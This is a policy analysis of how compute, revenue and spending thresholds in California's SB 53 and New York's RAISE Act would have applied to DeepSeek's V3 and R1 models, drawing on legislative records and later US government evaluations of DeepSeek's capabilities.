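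Even if the regulator had lowered the compute threshold enough to include V3, DeepSeek might still have qualified for a carve-out as a small business or an open-source developer. Arnold and Bernardo wanted the open-source carve-out to be reversible. The government could restrict a model if it showed that the model materially increased a particular risk, that lighter measures wouldn't be enough, and that the restriction was narrow. But this would be hard to show if the developer didn't have to report anything. A lighter tier therefore fits DeepSeek better than a full exclusion, because a small firm would still have to supply some information.

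Ball and Ramakrishnan raised a more basic objection to capability tests as a trigger. If a law applies only to developers whose models turn out to be dangerous, developers have a reason not to test for danger. This could do damage because the public relies heavily on the companies' own testing to learn about these dangers. Dangerous abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and researchers still disagree about which test results should cause concern. Outside tests would reduce the problem of developers avoiding testing, but they require a finished model and access to it. Access is easy with an open-weight model like R1, but by then the weights are already public.

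### The investors' case for revenue

Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz reached almost the opposite conclusion from the California group. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (May 2025), they argued that revenue was the best way to separate large developers from small ones. Their firm makes money when the AI startups it has invested in grow, and a high revenue threshold would probably exempt most of them.

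One argument about cost and compute thresholds compared AI with construction. Anyone who puts up a very expensive building is almost certainly a large developer, so a rule based on construction costs would sort builders by size quite well. But in AI, a small team with a lot of venture capital can spend as much on a model as a big company does. A cost or compute threshold would therefore catch startups trying to compete at the frontier, which are the ones investors care about most.

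They also thought such thresholds aged badly. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters. Two years later that would have covered most commercial models, and the largest open ones had about 670 billion. Pause AI's threshold was unusually low and measured size rather than compute, but it illustrates the general point Arnold and Bernardo made about fixed numbers.

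Their most interesting argument concerns how to work out what a model cost. Suppose one developer spends $40 million on the initial training and another spends $10 million on fine-tuning the result. It isn't obvious whether the second developer's model cost $10 million or $50 million. As a real case they took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1. DeepSeek started with V3 and used reinforcement learning to get it to produce reasoning traces, which are written-out solutions to problems. It selected the good ones and then fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them. Appenzeller and Perault gave three answers to the question of what this model cost:

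| What the calculation includes | Cost |
|---|---|
| The final fine-tuning run on Llama | Likely under $1,000 |
| The research that produced the reasoning traces | Very likely millions of dollars |
| All related research and development at both Meta and DeepSeek | Closer to $1 billion |

The lowest figure is probably too low, though not by enough to matter. They assumed about a million traces. At $2 per GPU hour, $1,000 buys 500 hours. If the chips ran as efficiently as they did for V3, that is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 1.5 billion tokens, or 1,500 tokens per trace. Reasoning traces are often longer than that. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would have cost about $3,400:

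6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^9) ≈ 2.1 × 10^21 operations ≈ 1,700 GPU hours

One sentence in the post applies the $1,000 figure to R1 itself. This must be a mistake, since R1's further training cost $294,000 and the post then describes the 70-billion-parameter model.

Whether the fine-tuned model comes near the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk also depends on what a regulator counts. The fine-tuning run used perhaps 2 × 10^21 operations, thousands of times below the threshold. If the Llama model learned from about as much text as Meta's 405-billion-parameter version, its original training took around 6.6 × 10^24 operations. Adding the compute used to train V3 and R1 brings the total to between 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.07 × 10^25, almost exactly at the threshold.

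Estimates of a model's cost can differ by a factor of a million depending on what is counted, but a legislature can choose a definition. Under SB 1047's definition, the distilled model cost a few thousand dollars at most, so the bill would not have covered it. Appenzeller and Perault warned that many models would exceed $100 million once research was included, but SB 1047 did not include it. The more serious problem is that DeepSeek spent only a few thousand dollars giving Llama reasoning skills that had cost far more to develop, and neither the price nor the compute of that last step reflects the earlier cost.

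A revenue threshold avoids these accounting questions, and a company with high revenue can usually afford lawyers and auditors. But the level of the threshold matters a great deal. The post mentions a $550 billion cutoff from a federal competition bill and a $100 billion revenue threshold from a Texas proposal as possible models, and criticises a $5 million threshold in Colorado as too low. In 2025 a $100 billion revenue threshold would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic along with DeepSeek, and a catastrophic-risk law that left out two of the leading developers would have very little point.

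Even with a lower threshold, revenue would have been a poor guide to what DeepSeek could afford, because High-Flyer was funding the company. Appenzeller and Perault acknowledged that revenue can also mislead in the other direction, because a startup with substantial sales may be spending all the proceeds on training. They did not discuss a company with small sales and a wealthy parent company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers a simpler measure of ability to pay, arguing that a developer with the resources for a frontier training run can probably cope with regulation too, because compliance would cost a small fraction of what it spends on development. That seems right if the rules require only a written safety plan, but much less certain if they require licences and inspections.

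Supporters of a revenue threshold also argued that revenue reflects how people use a model, and they thought governments should regulate use rather than development. Revenue works as a measure of use for a company that sells access to its models, but it works badly for open-weight models. Anyone can run R1 without paying DeepSeek, so a very widely used model may bring in almost nothing.

Another criticism came later from the free-market side, in *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the revenue threshold California eventually adopted. It argues that economists generally dislike such thresholds because two companies doing the same thing face different costs, and because a company's obligations jump suddenly when it crosses the threshold. It also notes that California's figure covers a company's total revenue, not only its revenue from AI, which is close to the California group's earlier point about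 large firms from other industries.

### A threshold for the biggest spenders

In the last proposal, from July 7, 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan kept the focus on the company but changed what to measure. They argued for entity-based regulation, which applies to companies based on features such as yearly research spending. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They offered the figure only as an illustration, and said a legislature could count spending on computing alone or combine spending with a compute threshold. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office. Such a rule would cover OpenAI, where he has since become head of strategic futures, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

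They argued that training compute was already failing as a measure of the frontier. OpenAI's next big advance after GPT-4 was o1, which improved mainly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and they thought it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full o1 in both subjects. If a leading lab's own small models can fall below a compute threshold, the problem extends beyond unusually efficient newcomers like DeepSeek. A rule that covers the lab would apply regardless of which of its models turned out to matter.

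They also argued that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or use several models together in a way that is riskier than using any one of them. They compared AI companies to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe account risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it ships, so regulators can approve it as a product. The bank comparison fits a company like OpenAI, which runs its models on its own servers and keeps changing them. An open-weight model like R1 is more like a drug in this respect, because nothing that happens inside DeepSeek can alter the copies people have already downloaded.

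The remaining reasons are practical. A threshold of $1 billion would leave startups alone and let a small regulator focus on a few companies. The list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models and is easier for legislators without technical training to follow. The law also wouldn't have to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because a covered company could report its findings at regular intervals.

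A company could try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that any attempt would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

They found it "perhaps more concerning" that the rule might cover too little. If dangerous abilities spread widely, a model well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, and its developer might spend far less than $1 billion. They still thought the largest developers would need their own rules, because new kinds of risk would probably appear among them first. They wrote that "we do not have any very good answer" to how everyone else should be regulated. A second, lower threshold might work if only a manageable number of firms had the dangerous capability, but they doubted that this would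 last. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement. They most clearly supported investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier AI.

This concession by Ball and Ramakrishnan is unusually frank, but it places the problem in the future and well behind the frontier. DeepSeek was already a problem for their threshold in January 2025, when it was only months behind. Even if the company had bought all of its estimated $500 million of chips in a single year, those purchases would have come to half the $1 billion trigger, and the rest of the cost of developing V3 and R1 was probably below $100 million. Their rule would therefore have excluded a company they themselves listed among the "frontier AI companies" that had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning methods.

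They could answer that they were designing an American statute with five to ten American firms in mind, all spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That is fair as long as no American company does what DeepSeek did. A combined trigger, which they mentioned as a sensible intermediate step, would not have covered DeepSeek on the basis of V3. It would apply to any developer that had trained a single model with 10^26 operations or $100 million of computing, and V3 was far below both.

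### What a threshold should track

In most industries, the companies with the riskiest products are usually also the leaders of the field and the ones best able to pay for compliance, so it would make little difference which of these groups a rule targeted. The choice mattered for DeepSeek because it had a model near the frontier, low revenue and a wealthy owner.

Bommasani and colleagues, like Arnold and Bernardo, judge a threshold mainly by how well it tracks risk. On this view, if R1 was about as dangerous as o1, a rule that covers o1 should also cover R1, whatever the size of the company. They can still accept an exemption for small firms, but only as a compromise that serves some other goal.

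Appenzeller and Perault cared about which companies could afford to comply. On that view, the exemption is meant to spare a small company with an excellent model, and R1 would be an example of the competition they wanted to protect. DeepSeek is a problem for their argument only because it could probably have afforded compliance.

Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted regulation to follow the frontier, largely because they thought its main job, for now, was to find out how serious the new risks are. The government learns less from a company that reproduces o1 a few months later than it could have learned from OpenAI. On this view, failing to cover DeepSeek is tolerable if the government can use what it learns from the leaders before others catch up. Outside estimates put DeepSeek six to ten months behind the American labs at the start of 2025. That might be long enough to issue a warning or tighten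 the security of some important systems, but it is very little time to prepare a country for a new biological threat.

The case for a size-based exemption depends on what the law requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan described a range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo. DeepSeek, or a startup with similar resources, could easily afford to publish a safety plan, so the case for exempting it from that requirement is weak. Constant inspection could put a small company out of business, so the case for an exemption would be much stronger, even if some risk went unregulated. It is therefore hard to say where a threshold belongs without first deciding what duties it triggers.

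California's legislators added a revenue test to SB 53 even though the duties they had settled on were fairly light. That summer, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to include more of the working group's transparency recommendations and to add a $100 million revenue threshold to the existing compute threshold, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, supported SB 53, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, although he still preferred entity-based regulation to compute thresholds.

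## California's and New York's revenue tests applied to DeepSeek

SB 53 gained its $100 million revenue test on July 16, 2025, four weeks after Bommasani and colleagues published their final warning against generic measures of company size. Until then, the bill applied to anyone who trained a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic had recently mentioned the $100 million figure in describing its own proposal for transparency rules, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July 16 hearing.

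The committee mainly wanted to spare startups, but it also presented the revenue test as a response to the California group's doubts about training compute. This second reason made less sense. Adding a revenue threshold to the compute threshold can only shorten the list of covered developers, so it can't bring in capable models that fall below the compute threshold, such as DeepSeek's. A revenue test also doesn't provide the closer scrutiny that the group wanted after a first filter by compute, because a company's revenue is no evidence of what its models can do.

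By September 2 the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of that day's version, only developers above both thresholds had to publish a safety protocol or report incidents. A firm with $400 million in revenue could have trained the most powerful model in the world without having to do either. Supporters saw the exemption as a strength, writing that the bill "would impose no burden on smaller companies". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed the bill, objected to a $100 million compute-cost threshold that SB 53 did not contain. It may have been thinking of SB 1047. But its concern that such a threshold could leave out smaller models with real risks applied equally to the revenue test.

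Three days later, another round of amendments gave smaller developers some duties. In a second analysis, dated September 11, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the fivefold increase in the revenue threshold, to $500 million, among several changes meant "to address opposition concerns". The list also included dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee gave no argument for the $500 million figure, which looks like the result of bargaining. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, testified that the final amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties.

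The committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, came close to describing DeepSeek at the hearing that day, though neither she nor Wiener named it. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), she asked about dangerous actors "from someplace in the world" who might have less than $500 million in revenue and so stay "under the radar". Wiener replied that he did not want to put the same obligations on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, because startups had fewer resources, and that smaller companies would still have simpler duties. This was a reasonable defence of sparing startups, but it did not address a company whose models are more capable than its low revenue suggests.

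Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

### Duties for large and small developers under SB 53

The final text of California's SB 53 (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer must also, together with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or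 escaping human control.

| SB 53 provision | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
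| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally | No | Yes |
| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

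The basic facts include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on its use. A smaller developer could publish all of this truthfully without revealing whether it had ever tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. The ban on false statements doesn't change this, since the developer can comply by not discussing the subject.

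Incident reports would be more informative, but the state has little power to enforce the reporting requirement against a smaller developer. The Act's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that concealed an incident would be breaking the law but would not face a fine under the Act. Whistleblower protections are stronger, because an employee can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees.

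Wiener told the committee that this protection also extended to smaller models. This is true only for staff at a company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. An engineer who worked only on small models at such a company would be protected if the job involved managing the risk of safety incidents. An engineer doing the same job at DeepSeek in January 2025 would not have been protected, even if they worked in California.

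The legislature knew that the exemption might not remain safe. The Act formally finds that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. A July version of SB 53 would have required California's Attorney General to promptly send the legislature a proposal on concluding that less wealthy developers, or developers well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk. The Attorney General would still have needed the legislature's approval to extend the law to those developers. The final Act does not include the duty to send a proposal.

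California's Department of Technology will review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. It must weigh much the same practical considerations as the California Report, such as how early a developer can know whether the law applies. The department can recommend any kind of threshold, including one based on capabilities, but only the legislature can adopt it.

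The department's instructions also call for the definition of a large frontier developer to cover "well-resourced" companies, a description that fits DeepSeek better than the revenue test does. A lab with low sales and a rich owner is well resourced in the ordinary sense, so the department could recommend measuring spending or assets without departing from the Act's stated purpose.

### New York's two versions of the RAISE Act

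New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without a revenue test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. That cost covered only the final training run, priced at average published American cloud rates when the run began, so earlier experiments and salaries did not count. A large developer was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on the final runs of such models.

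Under a second definition, a model was a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from a model above both thresholds and the new model's compute cost was more than $5 million.

The June version had only one tier, so a developer had either all of the duties or none. The duties were heavier than California's. A large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

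Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature finished passing the amendment on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The National Law Review reported that Hochul had negotiated the change from a compute-cost test to a revenue test to align New York's law with California's.

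The same article wrongly said that the amended law kept both the $100 million cost condition and the distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article of law that contained them and replaced it with definitions almost identical to California's. The new thresholds are more than 10^26 operations for a frontier developer and more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, for a large one.

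The two states now impose similar duties as well. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that they require the same safety frameworks and transparency reports. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but its law has no whistleblower protections. Large frontier developers there must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's running costs. As in California, only large developers face fines for failing to publish documents or report incidents, although New York's fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

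The amendment therefore weakened the law for the biggest developers but extended it to some that had been exempt. Under the June version, a company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million would have had no duties. Under the final law, it must publish basic facts about the model and report incidents.

### V3 and R1 under each version

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 well before any of these rules took effect, so the question is whether each version would have covered the models had it already been in force. When measuring compute, both states count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the same developer. V3's total was about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and R1's, including V3, was at most 4.1 × 10^24, or about 4 percent of the 10^26 threshold.

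| Version | Conditions for the full set of duties | Conditions that V3 and R1 failed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 before July 16, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Compute |
| SB 53 after the July amendment | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Compute |
| SB 53 on September 2, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Compute |
| SB 53 as signed | The same, with a lower tier for compute alone | Compute, for both tiers |
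| RAISE Act of June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million for the final run, plus $100 million in total on frontier models | Compute, final-run cost and total spending |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | The same as SB 53 as signed | Compute, for both tiers |

In every version of the two laws, the compute test excludes DeepSeek regardless of its revenue. V3 and R1 would still have been exempt if legislators had deleted the revenue tests or if DeepSeek had earned $10 billion in 2024. For the revenue test to affect R1, California would have had to lower its compute threshold by a factor of at least 24.

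In its July and September analyses, the committee gave R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, alongside OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the next sentence, it described frontier models as generally those that take the most computing power to train. SB 53 follows that description, which R1 does not fit.

The smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1 raise a harder legal question, because DeepSeek built some of them on models that Meta had trained. In *More on SB 53*, written shortly before the bill's final passage, Neil Chilson interprets the text as counting only the operations that a company performs itself, which would let a company fine-tune someone else's frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. A commenter on the article disagreed because the text says that the count includes the original training run. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter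 version of Llama falls below the threshold on either reading. Meta's training of Llama and DeepSeek's training of V3 and R1 add up to about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

### Whether the distillation clause would have covered DeepSeek

The distillation clause in New York's June version may have been written with DeepSeek in mind. Its $5 million threshold was just below the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, though the bill contained no explanation of the threshold. The clause was also the only provision in either state under which a model trained with far less than 10^26 operations could have counted as a frontier model.

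OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic later made a similar accusation about Claude. In material published with the Nature paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said this was not deliberate.

The difference between these accounts matters because the bill defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. Supervised learning usually means training on examples paired with the right answers. If DeepSeek collected answers from OpenAI's models and fine-tuned V3 on them, that would fit the definition. Training V3 on trillions of words of web text that happened to include such answers probably would not, because researchers usually call that kind of training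 self-supervised. The bill did not require intent, so DeepSeek could not have avoided the definition just by showing that it had not planned to copy anyone. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero would not fit the definition either.

Even if the accusations were completely true, the clause applied only if the model being copied had taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek finished V3 in December 2024, and no known model had crossed 10^26 operations by the end of that year. OpenAI keeps the figures for its recent models private, so one of them could have been over the threshold without outsiders knowing. On the public estimates, though, DeepSeek could have trained V3 entirely on OpenAI's answers without making it a frontier model under New York's bill. It would also have been difficult to show that V3 was "smaller" than the model it had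 copied, since OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its leading models.

V3 would probably have met the clause's cost condition. DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU hours, so the cost exceeds $5 million at any price above $1.79 an hour. R1's status is less clear because its additional training cost $294,000, so it would have passed $5 million only if the cost of V3 counted too. The bill referred to "the final training run of a model" and did not specify how to treat a model built on top of another.

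None of this would have given DeepSeek any duties, because those fell only on large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on the final runs of frontier models. At V3's price, DeepSeek would have needed to train 18 such models to reach that total. An earlier draft from the New York State Senate had put the $5 million figure into the definition of a large developer, but it also required more than $100 million in total. In practice, the distillation clause would have extended the obligations of companies that were already spending heavily to their cheap models. It would usefully have stopped a company like OpenAI from avoiding the rules by releasing a distilled version of its own best model, but it was a poor way to deal with a small competitor that distilled another company's model.

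Neither state's final law has an equivalent, so if a company trains a model on answers bought from a competitor, the competitor's training compute does not count towards the 10^26 threshold.

### A company with DeepSeek's revenue and a larger model

The revenue test would matter for a company that earned as little as DeepSeek but trained a model above 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's revenue is unlikely to have been near $500 million in 2025, since it would have had to sell about 227 trillion output tokens at R1's launch price to earn that much.

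In California, this company would still have to publish basic facts about its models, report incidents, avoid false statements and follow the whistleblower rules. It would not need a safety framework, risk assessments for released and internal models, or an anonymous reporting channel, and it would not face the law's fines. New York's law has no whistleblower rules but would otherwise divide the duties in much the same way. It would also exempt the company from registering and paying fees.

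If the company released open-weight models, as DeepSeek does, even the duties that still applied to it would produce little information. It would probably publish most of the basic facts anyway in its release documentation. It would have trouble reporting incidents, because it could not observe what people did with copies running on their own computers. One type of reportable incident, unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, hardly makes sense when the developer has made those parameters public.

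Chilson's main criticism of the revenue test is that a model's risk does not depend on how much its developer earns. A model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer if it comes from a small startup. If the legislature was worried about what large models could do, he argues, it had no principled reason to require a safety framework from one developer and not from another with an equally powerful model. Chilson thinks the risks are small and that SB 53 costs more than it is worth for companies of every size, so he was not asking for the law to cover more of them. But his objection applies equally if the risks are large.

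He also points out that the threshold can catch the wrong companies. About 9,100 American companies, including retailers and manufacturers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. A bank or hospital chain that trained its own frontier model would immediately be in the upper tier, though he expects few to try because licensing a model is much cheaper. A large company could also pay a small, exempt one to do the regulated work, a more serious possibility that he mentions only in general terms. For example, a retailer with $50 billion in sales could commission a frontier model from a startup, and the retailer's revenue would not count unless it controlled the startup.

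Chilson acknowledges a practical case for the exemption. Compliance programmes on this scale are expensive, so exempting smaller companies could keep the law from protecting incumbents and might encourage new companies to attempt very large training runs. He attributes the exemption to compromises Wiener had to make to win support and advises companies not to rely on it. He takes the legislature's finding about future risks from smaller developers as a sign that the exemption will narrow or disappear when there is the political will.

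The practical case for the revenue tests is weaker than it sounds, because the compute threshold already excludes nearly all small companies. At V3's efficiency, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 81 million GPU hours, or around $160 million at $2 an hour. Wiener told the committee that training at this scale was very expensive and that only a limited number of labs did it. According to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), few companies had publicly disclosed crossing the threshold by October 2025, though more were likely to do so within a year. A company that can spend $160 million on one training run can afford to write a safety framework, even if it has no customers yet.

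A company in this position would also have fewer duties under New York's amended law than under the original. At $160 million, its model would have met both the compute and cost conditions of the June version, so the company would have had every duty in the bill, including the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, it has only the basic duties. This result depends on the price of computing, because at Mowshowitz's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model just above the compute threshold would have been exempt from the June version.

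As computing gets cheaper, companies that really are small will begin to cross the compute threshold. The burden of complying will then be a better reason to exempt them than it was in 2025, but the number of powerful models without a published safety framework will also grow.

### Whether High-Flyer's income would count

All of this assumes that a company like DeepSeek would count as small. Both laws include the revenue of a company's affiliates, defined as any person or company that controls it, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". High-Flyer created and funded DeepSeek and shared staff with it. Funding and shared staff do not prove control, but DeepSeek had no outside investors at the start of 2025, so it is hard to see who other than High-Flyer or the people behind it could have controlled DeepSeek. Either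 arrangement would make the two companies affiliates.

The law firm Steptoe suggests in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that affiliates could even include major investors. Because the definition requires control, it probably wouldn't cover a venture capital firm with a 15 percent stake, but it could easily cover a hedge fund that set up its own AI lab.

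Whether High-Flyer's income exceeded $500 million is harder to establish. A hedge fund manager earns fees, typically a small percentage of the money it manages plus a share of the profits. If a manager charges 1 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits, its revenue in a year is:

revenue = assets × (0.01 + 0.20 × return)

With a return of 20 percent, the fees come to 5 percent of assets, and the manager needs $10 billion under management to earn $500 million. It needs only about $4.5 billion if the return is 50 percent, but $25 billion if the return is 5 percent. These fees are illustrative, not High-Flyer's, but they show that a large Chinese quantitative fund could plausibly pass the threshold in a very good year and miss it in an ordinary one.

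Patel and colleagues estimate that High-Flyer and DeepSeek spent over $500 million on chips, which also suggests they had a lot of money. But it does not show that they had $500 million in revenue in any one year, since they bought the chips over several years and could have paid for some of them out of savings.

Neither law defines gross revenue, and the definition could determine whether a hedge fund meets the threshold. Profits on clients' money mostly belong to the clients, so a manager would normally report only its fees as revenue. But if the manager controls the funds it runs, a regulator could argue that the funds are affiliates too and that their trading gains count. A fund with $5 billion in assets and a 10 percent return would then reach $500 million before counting any fees. It is also unclear whether profits from trading the firm's own money count. The drafters were presumably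 thinking of companies that sell things, and the revenue test works well for those.

A regulator would also have to identify a developer's affiliates. New York's final law would help considerably, because it requires a privately held large frontier developer to list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. However, only companies that count as large have to file the list. A company that left out its parent's revenue and concluded that it was small would never have to name the parent. California requires no ownership filing. Because DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, either state would also face the problem of enforcing its law abroad.

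If DeepSeek had trained a model above 10^26 operations, the affiliate rule could have put it in the upper tier even with almost no revenue of its own. Its tier would have depended on High-Flyer's results in the preceding calendar year, so DeepSeek might have needed a safety framework only after a good year for Chinese shares.

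## What was at stake in leaving DeepSeek's models uncovered: evidence from 2025 and 2026

V3 and R1 fell outside every version of the California and New York laws. How much that mattered depends on what the models could do and whether DeepSeek was already taking the precautions the laws would have required. Better evidence on both came later, when government testers in the United States and Britain evaluated DeepSeek's models. Much of that evidence concerns V4 Pro, released in April 2026. The usual formula puts V4 Pro's training compute at about a tenth of California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the compute test in the state laws would have excluded it too.

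### How far behind the frontier DeepSeek was

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

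The announcement was partly promotional. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results made it clear that "American AI dominates". The results are also weak evidence of how R1 compared with its rivals when it came out, because GPT-5 was about seven months newer. V3.1 was a fairer match, since it and GPT-5 were both released in August 2025.

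The second evaluation, from May 2026, is more useful because it puts a number on the lag. CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas and combined the results with a method from exam design, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

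probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. V4 Pro was closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

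| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
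| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

The eight-month lag is an average of very different gaps. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics competitions and on FrontierScience, but it trailed by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. CAISI gave each of the five areas equal weight, which is reasonable for a general ranking. For a law on catastrophic risk, hacking matters more than mathematics, so the relevant lag could be longer than eight months. The hacking score is also the least reliable, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the challenges.

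Two of the three benchmarks with wide gaps, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun them and have to trust an agency whose department had already declared the Americans the winners. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. Keeping the questions secret also prevents developers from training on them. V4 Pro's weaker scores on unpublished tests could mean that DeepSeek had tuned it to the public ones or that it is worse at unfamiliar work, and in either case the public scores would overstate what it can do.

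Public benchmarks show a smaller gap. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It says leading Chinese models scored 50 to 56 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, 5 to 10 points behind GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. The think tank estimated that Chinese models were 3 to 12 months behind overall, a range wide enough to include nearly every other estimate.

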